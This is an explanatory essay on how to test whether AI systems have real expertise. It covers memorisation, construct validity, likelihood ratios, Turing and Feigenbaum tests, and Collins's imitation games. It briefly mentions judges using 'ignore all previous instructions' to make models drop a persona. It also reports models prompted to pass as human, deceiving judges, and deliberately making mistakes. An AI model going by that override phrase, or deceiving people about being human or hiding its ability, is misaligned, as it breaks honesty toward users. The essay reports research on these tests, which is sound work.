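# How to judge whether an AI system has genuine expertise: imitation tests, new problems, transfer and expert review

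## Expertise, memorisation and what makes a test informative

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems often need to know whether a system can do the work of an expert, such as a physician, programmer or mathematician, or only produce text that resembles an expert's. The usual test is to ask questions with known answers and count the correct replies. Students sometimes see exam questions in advance, but the problem is much worse for large language models because they learn by predicting the next piece of text across enormous collections of human writing, which may include the test questions.

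Suppose an examiner asks two systems how many ways a convex hexagon can be cut into triangles, using straight cuts between corners that never cross. Both correctly answer 14. One system worked it out by fixing a side of the hexagon, noting that the triangle on that side must have its third corner at one of the hexagon's other four corners, counting the ways to cut up what remained in each case, and adding 5, 2, 2 and 5. The other had stored the question and its answer from a puzzle book. The examiner cannot tell the systems apart from their answers, and asking for the working may not help, since puzzle books print that too. Asking how many ways a convex octagon can be cut into four-sided pieces, with the same kind of cuts, might help, because the first system can adapt its method to reach 12, while the second can do so only if the book also covered that case.

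Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a correct answer can come from memorisation, from learned associations between words, or from a search through intermediate steps, and that the answer alone does not show which. Some questions can only be answered from memory. One of their examples, from a widely used multiple-choice test, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof (the appeal to ignorance), which a person who had never met the name could not derive. For other questions, the way a model reaches the answer can change with exposure. A model that has seen three school-mathematics problems of a certain style may still need to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next by something like habit, even if the exact wording is new. Nwadike and colleagues propose that evaluators grade the intermediate steps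 as well as the answer, which narrows the possibilities but does not rule out memorisation.

### Expertise, general capability and transfer

Expertise is reliable, high-quality performance on the problems of a field, including problems the expert has not met before. This definition leaves out reputation because, in some fields, people whom their peers regard as experts do no better than novices on the field's central tasks. Ericsson makes this point in *An Introduction to the Second Edition*, from the Cambridge handbook on expertise, using the examples of picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and making forecasts. But in chess or medical diagnosis, where objective criteria exist, experts consistently do better than others on representative tasks.

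General capability is ability that holds across new problems and fields, not only on material close to the training data. A person can acquire remarkable expertise without it. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes a college student who practised recalling strings of digits for well over a year and went from about seven digits to 70 or more. He knew many running times and read the digits as times, so he remembered 3591 as a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could recall only about seven.

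Switching from digits to letters tests transfer, which is the use in one task or field of something learned in another. In an early experiment that the National Research Council also recounts, two groups of children threw darts at a target 12 inches under water. One group had heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes the target appear out of place, and the other had only practised. Both groups did equally well at 12 inches, so a test at that depth alone would have rated them as equals. When the experimenters moved the target to a depth of 4 inches, the children who knew about refraction did much better.

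Transfer can mean applying what was learned to a slightly different task or to a new field of knowledge. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) sorts studies of transfer along nine dimensions and rejects any single estimate of how much transfer occurs. A claim that an AI system "transfers" therefore means little until someone specifies what the system learned and what it applied that learning to.

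### Degrees of memorisation

Memorisation means producing an answer from stored training examples or close templates, and it comes in degrees. Suppose a system is asked how many ways a convex hexagon can be cut into triangles along diagonals that don't cross. In verbatim recall, it returns the answer, 14, that it stored with the question. In filling in a known template, it puts the number of sides into a stored formula for any convex polygon. In adapting a nearby solution, it alters a stored argument about triangles to handle four-sided pieces. In applying a general method, it breaks a counting problem into smaller problems of the same kind, whether or not the problem involves polygons. Most people would call verbatim recall memorisation and the general method ability, but would disagree about the cases in between.

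Language models can reproduce a passage exactly for different reasons. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied Pythia, a family of language models whose training text researchers can search. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), produced the next 32 exactly. Some of these passages, such as software licences and Bible quotations, recurred many times in the training text. Others followed a pattern so predictable, such as a run of rising numbers, that a model could reproduce them without having seen them. The rest were neither frequent nor predictable, and their share of all memorised passages grew from 4.49% in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. This matters to examiners because a model may have memorised a test question even if it appeared only a few times in the training text.

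Researchers also have no sharp line between memorising and generalising. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, offers none and uses an intuitive notion. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a later survey, describes models combining several overlapping or similar passages, which is neither quotation nor invention. Models can also generalise from facts they have memorised, as they did in the experiments in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025). Evidence that a system has stored something relevant therefore does not show that it can only recall it.

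Human experts also memorise a great deal. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) analysed 76,562 chess games played in 2008 and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, each useful in only one situation. Experts rely on familiar material even when they have to work out a solution. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), players working on positions from openings they specialised in performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger in general skill. But familiarity can also hurt performance. In *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?*, a familiar but inferior solution kept experts from finding the best one, and reduced their problem solving to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker.

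Grandmasters play somewhat worse outside their own openings, but still far better than most people. Expertise, in a machine or a person, should therefore be judged by how well performance holds up as problems become less like the memorised ones.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) measured that fall-off in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They gave language models 500 positions of each of three kinds and asked for the best move. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The intermediate ones came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none was in the database. For the unfamiliar ones, the researchers placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random. Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of intermediate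 ones and 51.6% of unfamiliar ones. This is the most telling result in the study because the rules of chess are the same in all three, and a player who knows the rules should not break them more often when the board looks odd.

The drop in move quality is harder to interpret, because odd positions may be more difficult and Pleiss and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Human experts certainly lose some of their advantage on such boards. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* recounts the classic finding that their large advantage in remembering positions did not carry over to randomly rearranged pieces, although Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that some advantage remains. The test's design is of more lasting interest than its scores,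 which come from models released between 2023 and February 2026 and run mostly at their lowest reasoning setting. Allowing GPT-5 moderate reasoning cut its average loss per move by 72%, though the loss was still about 25 times as high in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones.

### Construct validity

A test of expertise needs construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the idea for qualities such as anxiety, for which no single observation can serve as the standard. They distinguished it from predictive validity, the degree to which test results forecast performance outside the test. In their example, scores on a test correlate with sweating palms in students who have just heard that they failed an examination. The test might measure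 anxiety or academic ambition. To find out which, one can threaten the students' finances instead and check whether the scores still correlate with sweating.

A test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only the scores. A language model trained on material resembling a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is in the same position as a coached pupil. Cronbach and Meehl also held that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A good score on word problems may support the inference that a system can do school arithmetic without supporting the inference that it can reason. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the quality it is meant to measure, the theory of that quality may be wrong, or the experiment may have been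 poor. An AI system that scores badly may lack the ability or may have had trouble with the required answer format.

Existing benchmarks meet this standard unevenly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were of disputed concepts. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The choice of questions can also mislead in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a score on it does not predict performance with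 larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues also warn about contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers are in a system's training data or the system can access them during the test. They add that even memorised fragments of an answer, or closely related material, can spoil a result. Their review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through those conferences, so it provides little information about the newest tests.

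### The likelihood ratio

Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could generally express a test's construct validity. The likelihood ratio, however, can express how far one particular result should change an opinion. It is the probability of the result if the system has the ability, divided by its probability if the system lacks the ability. Multiplying the odds that the system has the ability before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

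Suppose an examiner starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a system has some ability. Test A is passed by 90% of systems with the ability and 60% of those without it, perhaps because the questions have been public for years. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, which raises the probability that the system has the ability from 50% to 60%. Test B uses new, harder problems, and is passed by only 70% of systems with the ability and 5% of those without it. A pass on this test multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.05, or 14, which raises the probability from 50% to 93%. A failure multiplies the odds by the ratio of the failure rates, which is 0.10/0.40 for test A and 0.30/0.95 for test B.

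| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with the ability | 90% | 70% |
| Pass rate without the ability | 60% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 14 |
| Probability of the ability after a pass | 60% | 93% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Probability of the ability after a failure | 20% | 24% |

The pass rates are invented, and treating an ability as something a system either has or lacks is a simplification. Still, the example shows that the two tests are useful for different things, which raw scores don't reveal. Test B is better for showing that a system has the ability, because so few systems without it pass. The easy test A is slightly better for showing that a system lacks the ability, because nearly every able system passes it. The probability after a pass also depends on the starting odds. If the examiner had initially thought that only one such system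 in ten had the ability, a pass on test B would raise the probability to 61%, and a pass on test A would raise it to 14%.

In practice, the pass rate among systems without the ability is hard to estimate. Nobody has a set of systems known to lack the ability to try the test on, so examiners mostly have to argue that the rate is low by ruling out easy ways to pass without it.

Ratios from several tests can also be multiplied, but only if the tests are independent, meaning that passing one does not make passing another more likely, either among systems with the ability or among those without it. Ten passes on ten independent tests like A would give a ratio of about 58 and a probability of 98%. But if all ten tests draw on one public source, and the 60% of systems without the ability that pass do so because they have stored that source, the same systems will pass all ten. Ten passes are then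 no more informative than one, and the probability stays at 60% at best. This is why Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions about dissimilar behaviours than to predictions about similar ones. A second test adds the most information when whatever lets an incapable system pass the first would not help it pass the second.

Researchers have drawn on four kinds of evidence, each with different weaknesses. In an imitation test, a judge questions participants without knowing their identities and must say which is the human, or which is the expert. A participant may be able to pass by speaking a field's language fluently without being able to do its work, which the sociologist Harry Collins calls interactional expertise. Tests with new problems use questions whose answers the system should not have memorised, either because someone has altered a familiar problem or because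 nobody has published a solution. Transfer tests give the system a task in an unfamiliar form or field and measure how much of its performance it retains. In expert review, practitioners in the field grade the system's work, preferably without knowing who or what produced it.

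## Imitation tests with ordinary judges

The best-known imitation test began as a game for three people. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) imagined a man and a woman exchanging typed messages with a judge in another room. The judge must work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the judge would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question to replace that of whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the version researchers now call the Turing test, the judge must say which of two hidden witnesses is human.

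Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This was a forecast and not part of the test, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, though some later researchers took it to mean that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. Turing's own standard was how often the man fools the judge. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having 37 judges play the original game with no time limit. Only 16 of them (43%) identified the man, which is statistically no different from guessing. A pass mark of 50%, where judges pick the machine as the human about as often as they pick the real person, is therefore close to what Turing asked for.

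Turing conceded that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would be exposed by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in its own way yet be unable to pass for a man. Turing replied that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine played the game well. However, a machine's failure may show only that its style is unlike a person's.

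### One witness or two

Turing compared a version of the imitation game with a single witness to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the author of a sonnet why a line mentions a summer's day and not a spring day. The author answers that a spring day wouldn't scan, and the examiner suggests a winter's day, which would. A student who had memorised a commentary on the poem might be able to answer the first question, but each answer leads to another question that is harder to prepare for.

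Several early tests of large language models used this two-party form. *Who are you?* describes one in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. Players correctly identified the model in 60% of the games against one. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people online and allowed five minutes per conversation. Judges thought OpenAI's GPT-4 was human in 54% of conversations with it, and thought real people were human in 67%.

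Whether GPT-4 passed depends on whether it is compared with chance or with real people. Judges were no better than chance at recognising it as a machine, but they judged real people to be human significantly more often. Two-party scores also depend on how suspicious the judges are, since a judge who doubts everyone lowers the scores of humans as well as machines. In the three-party form, the judge knows that exactly one witness is human and has to choose, so general suspicion no longer matters. The judge can also compare the two sets of answers directly.

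In either form, a machine could do well because the judges are careless or gullible. Jones and Bergen checked for this by including ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) explains that ELIZA looks for keywords and responds to the one it ranks highest. If someone types that her father is afraid of everybody, it picks "father" over "everybody" and asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father. When it finds no keyword, it may return to an earlier remark that contained the word "my". The program has about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In the two-party experiment, judges took ELIZA for a human 22% of the time. They could therefore recognise some machines, although ELIZA is an easy one to recognise.

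### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026) preregistered their next experiment, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, by recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and, separately, 158 online workers. Each participant played four rounds as judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the human and gave a reason. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

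The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also included recent news and the instructions given to human participants. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The baselines were ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o, which received only the basic prompt.

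The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human. A model passed if its share was not significantly below half, provided that ELIZA's share was significantly below half.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
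| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both models passed with the persona. This definition of a pass is lenient when there are few games, because a small experiment may fail to detect a real difference. With the basic prompt, for example, GPT-4.5 won only 32 of its 76 games among the online workers, which still counted as indistinguishable from a human. But the main result doesn't depend on this leniency, since both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than they chose the real person.

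The undergraduates were better judges than the online workers. They could ask each other about campus lunch spots and current slang, and they also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. Most of them still picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students as the human.

### Longer conversations and other judges

Temtsin and colleagues blamed the five-minute limit for earlier reports that models had passed. When they let judges take as long as they liked, 36 of 37 identified GPT-4-Turbo, after an average of about 14 minutes. But within their data, longer games did not produce more correct answers. Jones and Bergen then repeated their own experiment with 205 online workers and a fixed length of 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

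More time therefore doesn't explain why the two teams' results differ. The model may explain the difference, since GPT-4-Turbo is older. The prompt may also explain it, because Temtsin and colleagues told their model to write in formal language with frequent grammatical mistakes, whereas Jones and Bergen asked for slang.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish. They expected the judges to win because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In May 2026, 36 people completed games against GPT-5.2 that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, judges who could pick the human two times in three might have produced this result. Each game also contained only about five questions,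 because every participant was answering another judge's questions at the same time. The software gave the model the length of the human's answer, which removed one clue.

The most interesting part of the Finnish experiment is that the model proposed its own prompt. Segersven and Henttonen asked GPT-5.2 for instructions for passing the test, and it described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, hesitates, forgets details and avoids balanced arguments. GPT-5.2 could evidently work out how to appear human when asked, whereas Bergen had said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that earlier models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to figure out what this would take.

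It is unclear whether training would make people better judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 50 people each read 50 transcripts of two-party tests and decide whether the witness was human. The readers did not improve as they went along, but nobody told them which verdicts were correct, so they had little to learn from. Knowing more about language models helped neither these readers nor the judges in the three-party experiments. For future work, Jones and Bergen suggest giving judges practice with feedback and recruiting experts in AI or psychology.

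Results also depend on the medium. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges were right 73% of the time about spoken dialogue, although Turing had deliberately excluded voices from his test. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used written group discussions, people picked out the human one 61% of the time and did not do significantly better when the discussions were longer.

### What the judges asked

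Turing imagined judges asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves. In the five-minute three-party games, 61% of conversations included small talk about the witness's day or personal details, and half included questions about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. Only 12% included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. To explain their verdicts, judges most often cited linguistic style, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation.

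Judges did best when they said something bizarre, such as a string of nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, which sometimes makes a language model drop its role. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been more skilful anyway. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective, although judges who asked about human experiences in the 2024 experiment were right 75% of the time. The two experiments differ in format and in models, but the contrast suggests that questions that expose one generation of models may not work on the next.

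Some judges relied on misleading clues. In the Finnish games, participants cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 judgements. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. They apparently believed that a model could not write casual Finnish, so they mistook the model for the human when it did.

Ordinary judges also made little use of follow-up questions, which are the main strength of Turing's oral examination. Rathi and colleagues found that people who questioned the witness themselves were right 64% of the time, while people who only read the transcripts were right 60% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the live judges had pursued weak answers as a good examiner does, they would probably have had a bigger advantage, although the readers also benefited from any good questions the live judges asked.

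### What a pass measures

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, and how little it fits the judge's idea of an AI. If it measured how human a witness is, no machine could beat a real person at it. Judges' expectations also explain some of ELIZA's wins, since several judges picked it because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

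The persona results show that a score depends little on what a system knows. GPT-4.5 had the same training with either prompt, but its score rose from 36% to 73% when it was given a character to play. GPT-4o's low score is misleading for the same reason. Readers of the transcripts used by Rathi and colleagues took GPT-4o for a human 30% of the time with a minimal prompt and 84% of the time with a casual, error-prone persona. More capable models also do not reliably score higher. In the two-party experiment, Jones and Bergen found no significant difference between GPT-4 and its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5, which scored 50%.

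Displaying knowledge can make a system lose the game. Among the reasons judges gave, one of the best predictors of a correct verdict was that the human witness didn't know something. Turing foresaw this and expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In his specimen dialogue, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives an answer that is off by 100. The prompt for the two-party experiment likewise included an instruction not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and mathematics. A system that answered a medical question as fully and quickly as a good specialist would probably lose to a student who didn't know the answer.

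A pass is therefore probably little evidence of expertise, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Whether or not a system has expertise, it can pass with a suitable persona and fail without one.

Jones and Bergen deny that the models won through superficial tricks. To win half its games, they argue, a machine must seem more human than half of the real people it meets, and superficial features alone cannot achieve that. This seems to claim too much, because the comparison is only as demanding as the judge's way of making it. A judge who goes by slang will prefer whichever witness uses more of it. The argument does show that the persona was not enough by itself. The models also had to follow a conversation, answer the judge's questions and stay in character, which ELIZA cannot do. A pass is good evidence that a model can do these things and can deceive people in short conversations.

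### Block's stored conversations

Block thought that human judges were a poor standard, because clever programs may fool them and because they may reject an intelligent machine with an unfamiliar style. But his main argument would apply even if the judges were perfect. He starts with an improved definition, under which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything that anyone types, and describes a machine that meets this definition but has no intelligence.

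The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, a machine could find the listed conversations that begin with it, pick one at random and print the second sentence. After the judge replies, it would do the same with the three sentences so far and print the fourth. It could continue like this for an hour without saying anything foolish. According to Block, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

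Every pun the stored-conversation machine makes is one that a programmer had already thought of and written down. Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could produce replies of its own, even though people design it too. He compares the stored-conversation machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, so no test of behaviour alone can settle the matter.

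The natural objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the judge chooses among only 1,000 remarks at each turn, treating remarks that call for the same reply as a single remark. The machine needs a separate reply for each possible sequence of remarks, so a conversation in which the judge speaks *n* times requires about 1,000ⁿ replies.

| Judge's remarks | Stored replies needed |
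|---|---|
| 4 (a typical five-minute game) | 10¹² |
| 11 (a typical 15-minute game) | 10³³ |
| 27 | 10⁸¹ |

The last figure exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰. Block anticipated complaints about how heavily he relied on the phrase "in principle". The machine's impossibility does not answer his objection to the definition, because a definition of intelligence should also classify imaginary machines correctly. But examiners test only machines that exist. If none of these can contain Block's store, a pass can still be evidence of intelligence, though not proof.

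This argument rules out the simplest suspicion about a language model that holds its own for 15 minutes, which is that it looks up whole conversations. Even a training collection of 100 trillion words (10¹⁴) could not contain replies to 10³³ different conversations. The argument is much weaker for the five-minute games, because storing a trillion replies is conceivable.

ELIZA shows that the reply is also wrong to assume that a program without intelligence can pass only by storing everything. With two hundred lines of code and hardly any memory, it won 23% of its games against real people. A language model can do far better by storing common replies to common remarks, along with patterns for adapting and combining them. This is a kind of generalisation, because the model has to treat many different conversations alike. But it may be limited to chatting and tell us nothing about how the model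 would handle an unusual legal case.

The strength of the reply therefore depends on what the judge asks. Most ordinary judges ask about weekends, feelings and the weather, and people have written so much about these subjects that a model can draw on many close examples. It has fewer close examples of the awkward cases that a specialist might raise, as in the version of the test that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed, where an expert is the judge.

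## Imitation tests with expert questioners

Feigenbaum built expert systems, programs that solve hard problems in a narrow field using knowledge that people wrote down for them. Some performed at a world-class level, but none could have passed Turing's test. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he objected that Turing's judge has to combine many dimensions of intelligence into one verdict. A machine that invented physical theories as well as Einstein would still fail if it handled ordinary language badly.

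### The Feigenbaum test

In Feigenbaum's alternative, the organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US National Academy plays against the computer, and another member from the same field judges without knowing which player is which. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague, and then says which player is the human. The organisers can repeat the game with different pairs of academicians to improve the statistics, and can restrict the conversation to the field's usual jargon so that the computer doesn't lose for lack of everyday language. The computer succeeds if, in at least one field, the judge cannot reliably tell it from the human.

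Feigenbaum thought Turing's test mostly measured breadth, because the judge can bring up anything people care about. He wanted to test depth of reasoning, "that which distinguishes the Einstein from you and me". He expected depth to be the easier goal, since computer scientists knew more about reasoning than about building huge stores of knowledge. Language models have arguably reversed that order, because their training text gave them breadth early.

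His test would, however, measure knowledge as well as reasoning. Feigenbaum believed the main lesson of expert systems was that knowledge of the field matters more than powerful reasoning. He wrote that if he fell ill in his office at Stanford, he would want his colleagues to take him to the Medical School and not to the Mathematics Department, which had some of the best reasoners in the world. He expected a machine that did well in his test to succeed largely because of what it knew, so whether a pass shows more than stored knowledge depends on the problems the judge sets.

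The pass mark is also low. Suppose each field has ten rounds and the judges can spot the machine three times in four. To rule out guessing at the usual 5% level, they would need at least nine correct verdicts out of ten in a field. Judges this good would manage that about 24% of the time in one field and about 1.5% of the time in all three, so the machine would almost certainly pass.

A machine could also fail the test by being too good. Feigenbaum remarked that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to tell from the human scientist because it would offer new solutions and theories that stood up to examination. Failure is therefore weak evidence against expertise unless the judge also explains how they identified the machine.

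### Talking physics and doing physics

An expert judge can notice errors that an ordinary judge would miss, but might still mistake a good talker for a good practitioner. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, distinguishes the talker's interactional expertise from the practitioner's contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists for years. Collins distinguishes it from bluffing because it allows people to make sound technical judgements, and he thinks that peer reviewers and managers of large scientific projects depend on it.

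Collins also proposes a stronger hypothesis, which he calls a bold conjecture, that a person with as much interactional expertise as possible would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that used only language. He suggests that someone who had been blind and in a wheelchair since birth could come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player just by talking to players. As partial support, he cites experiments in which blind people tried to pass as sighted and sighted people tried to pass as blind. The blind people, who spend their lives talking with sighted people, did far better (86% against 13%).

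If the conjecture is true, no imitation test conducted in words can distinguish the two kinds of expertise. Collins tested the conjecture on himself. He had studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime) since 1972, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with his fellow sociologists. By his own account, he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus. In the mid-2000s, a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and the other two thought he was the physicist.

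The test with one sociologist and nine judges shows that someone can pass without being able to do the work, so passing a test based on talk does not establish that ability. Such a small test is a poor basis for estimating how often outsiders can pass.

The rules of the test banned mathematical questions. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and Robert Evans, objects that one mathematical problem would have exposed the sociologist. Collins and Evans replied that physicists do not calculate in meetings or when they referee papers, and that many hardly need mathematics. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist about this, and he said that mathematics was central to his work.

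This objection suggests that Feigenbaum's judge, who is free to set problems, has a stronger test than the physicists who judged Collins. Calculation is part of the work of physics, so a judge who sets a calculation sees the candidate do some of that work. In mathematics or programming, where practitioners produce most of their work in writing, a typed examination can test much of their contributory expertise. In experimental physics, it can test the calculations but can't show whether the candidate could build a detector.

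Collins took a more elaborate test in 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, and described it in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2017). A physics professor at Cardiff wrote eight questions. One was whether two overlapping signals could be separated if they came from identical pairs of neutron stars that merged a second apart. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups then marked the 72 answers in random order, from 1 (does not know gravitational-wave physics) to 4 (knows it), so the maximum score for one person's eight answers was 32.

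| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 physicists in other specialties | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 18 | 20 | 19 |

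The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above everyone else, including scientists who worked in the same department. Social scientists with no connection to the subject gave all four groups nearly the same marks. A high mark is therefore good evidence that someone knows the field only when it comes from a specialist. But even the specialists' marks barely distinguished gravitational-wave physicists from Collins, a sociologist who can discuss the field but doesn't practise it.

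One of Collins's mistakes shows how interactional expertise goes out of date. Asked why a future detector should be underground, he emphasised the gravitational effect of air whose density changes with the wind. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since concluded that small seismic ripples mattered more. Collins had missed the change and at first thought the physicists were wrong. A language model can fall behind in the same way after its training ends, unless it can look things up.

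### The model of Daniel Dennett

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, tested whether specialists could recognise a machine's answers in their own field. They took GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and trained it further on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett and the model ten questions on subjects such as free will, consciousness and God. For each question they collected four answers from the model, discarding some that were too short and two for other reasons, but none for poor quality. Judges saw these four beside Dennett's own answer and had to pick his.

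The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected at least 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog, most of whom had advanced degrees in the subject, did about as well, at 48%. Ordinary online participants, who had to pick the answer of "the actual human philosopher", scored 24%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

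Knowledge of philosophy clearly helped, but the experts may have recognized some of Dennett's answers from his use of first names rather than from the philosophy. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used surnames. On whether a robot could have beliefs, only five of the 25 experts chose Dennett's answer, and 11 chose the same machine answer. Dennett later said he wished he had added a sentence to his answer.

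The model had not simply copied its answers from the training texts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues searched its 3,240 words of answers for runs of six or more words that also occurred in those texts and found 21, mostly stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". This rules out long verbatim recall, but the model could still have reused Dennett's familiar positions, as the extra training was meant to make it do.

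The answers were also short and fixed, so an expert who suspected an answer was empty could not ask its author to defend it. On free will, the most popular choice was a machine answer that called the question "huge and complex" and pointed out that there are different types of freedom. Philosophers who share Dennett's view often begin this way, but the difficult part is explaining which types matter and why.

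### Specialists and newer models

Later studies have let specialists ask their own questions. In the pilot study *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (2025), Segersven and Arminen had rock climbers ask anything they thought would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas of conversation, but its answers about bodily experience revealed that it was not a climber. According to Segersven and Henttonen's summary, it got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

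This does not clearly count against Collins's conjecture. The conjecture implies that a person in a wheelchair could learn such things from talk, but ChatGPT-4 had learned from text, without the years of conversation that Collins considers necessary. It is also unclear how much the failure matters. The test would count an unconvincing account of fear on a rock face against a system that might still give excellent advice about ropes.

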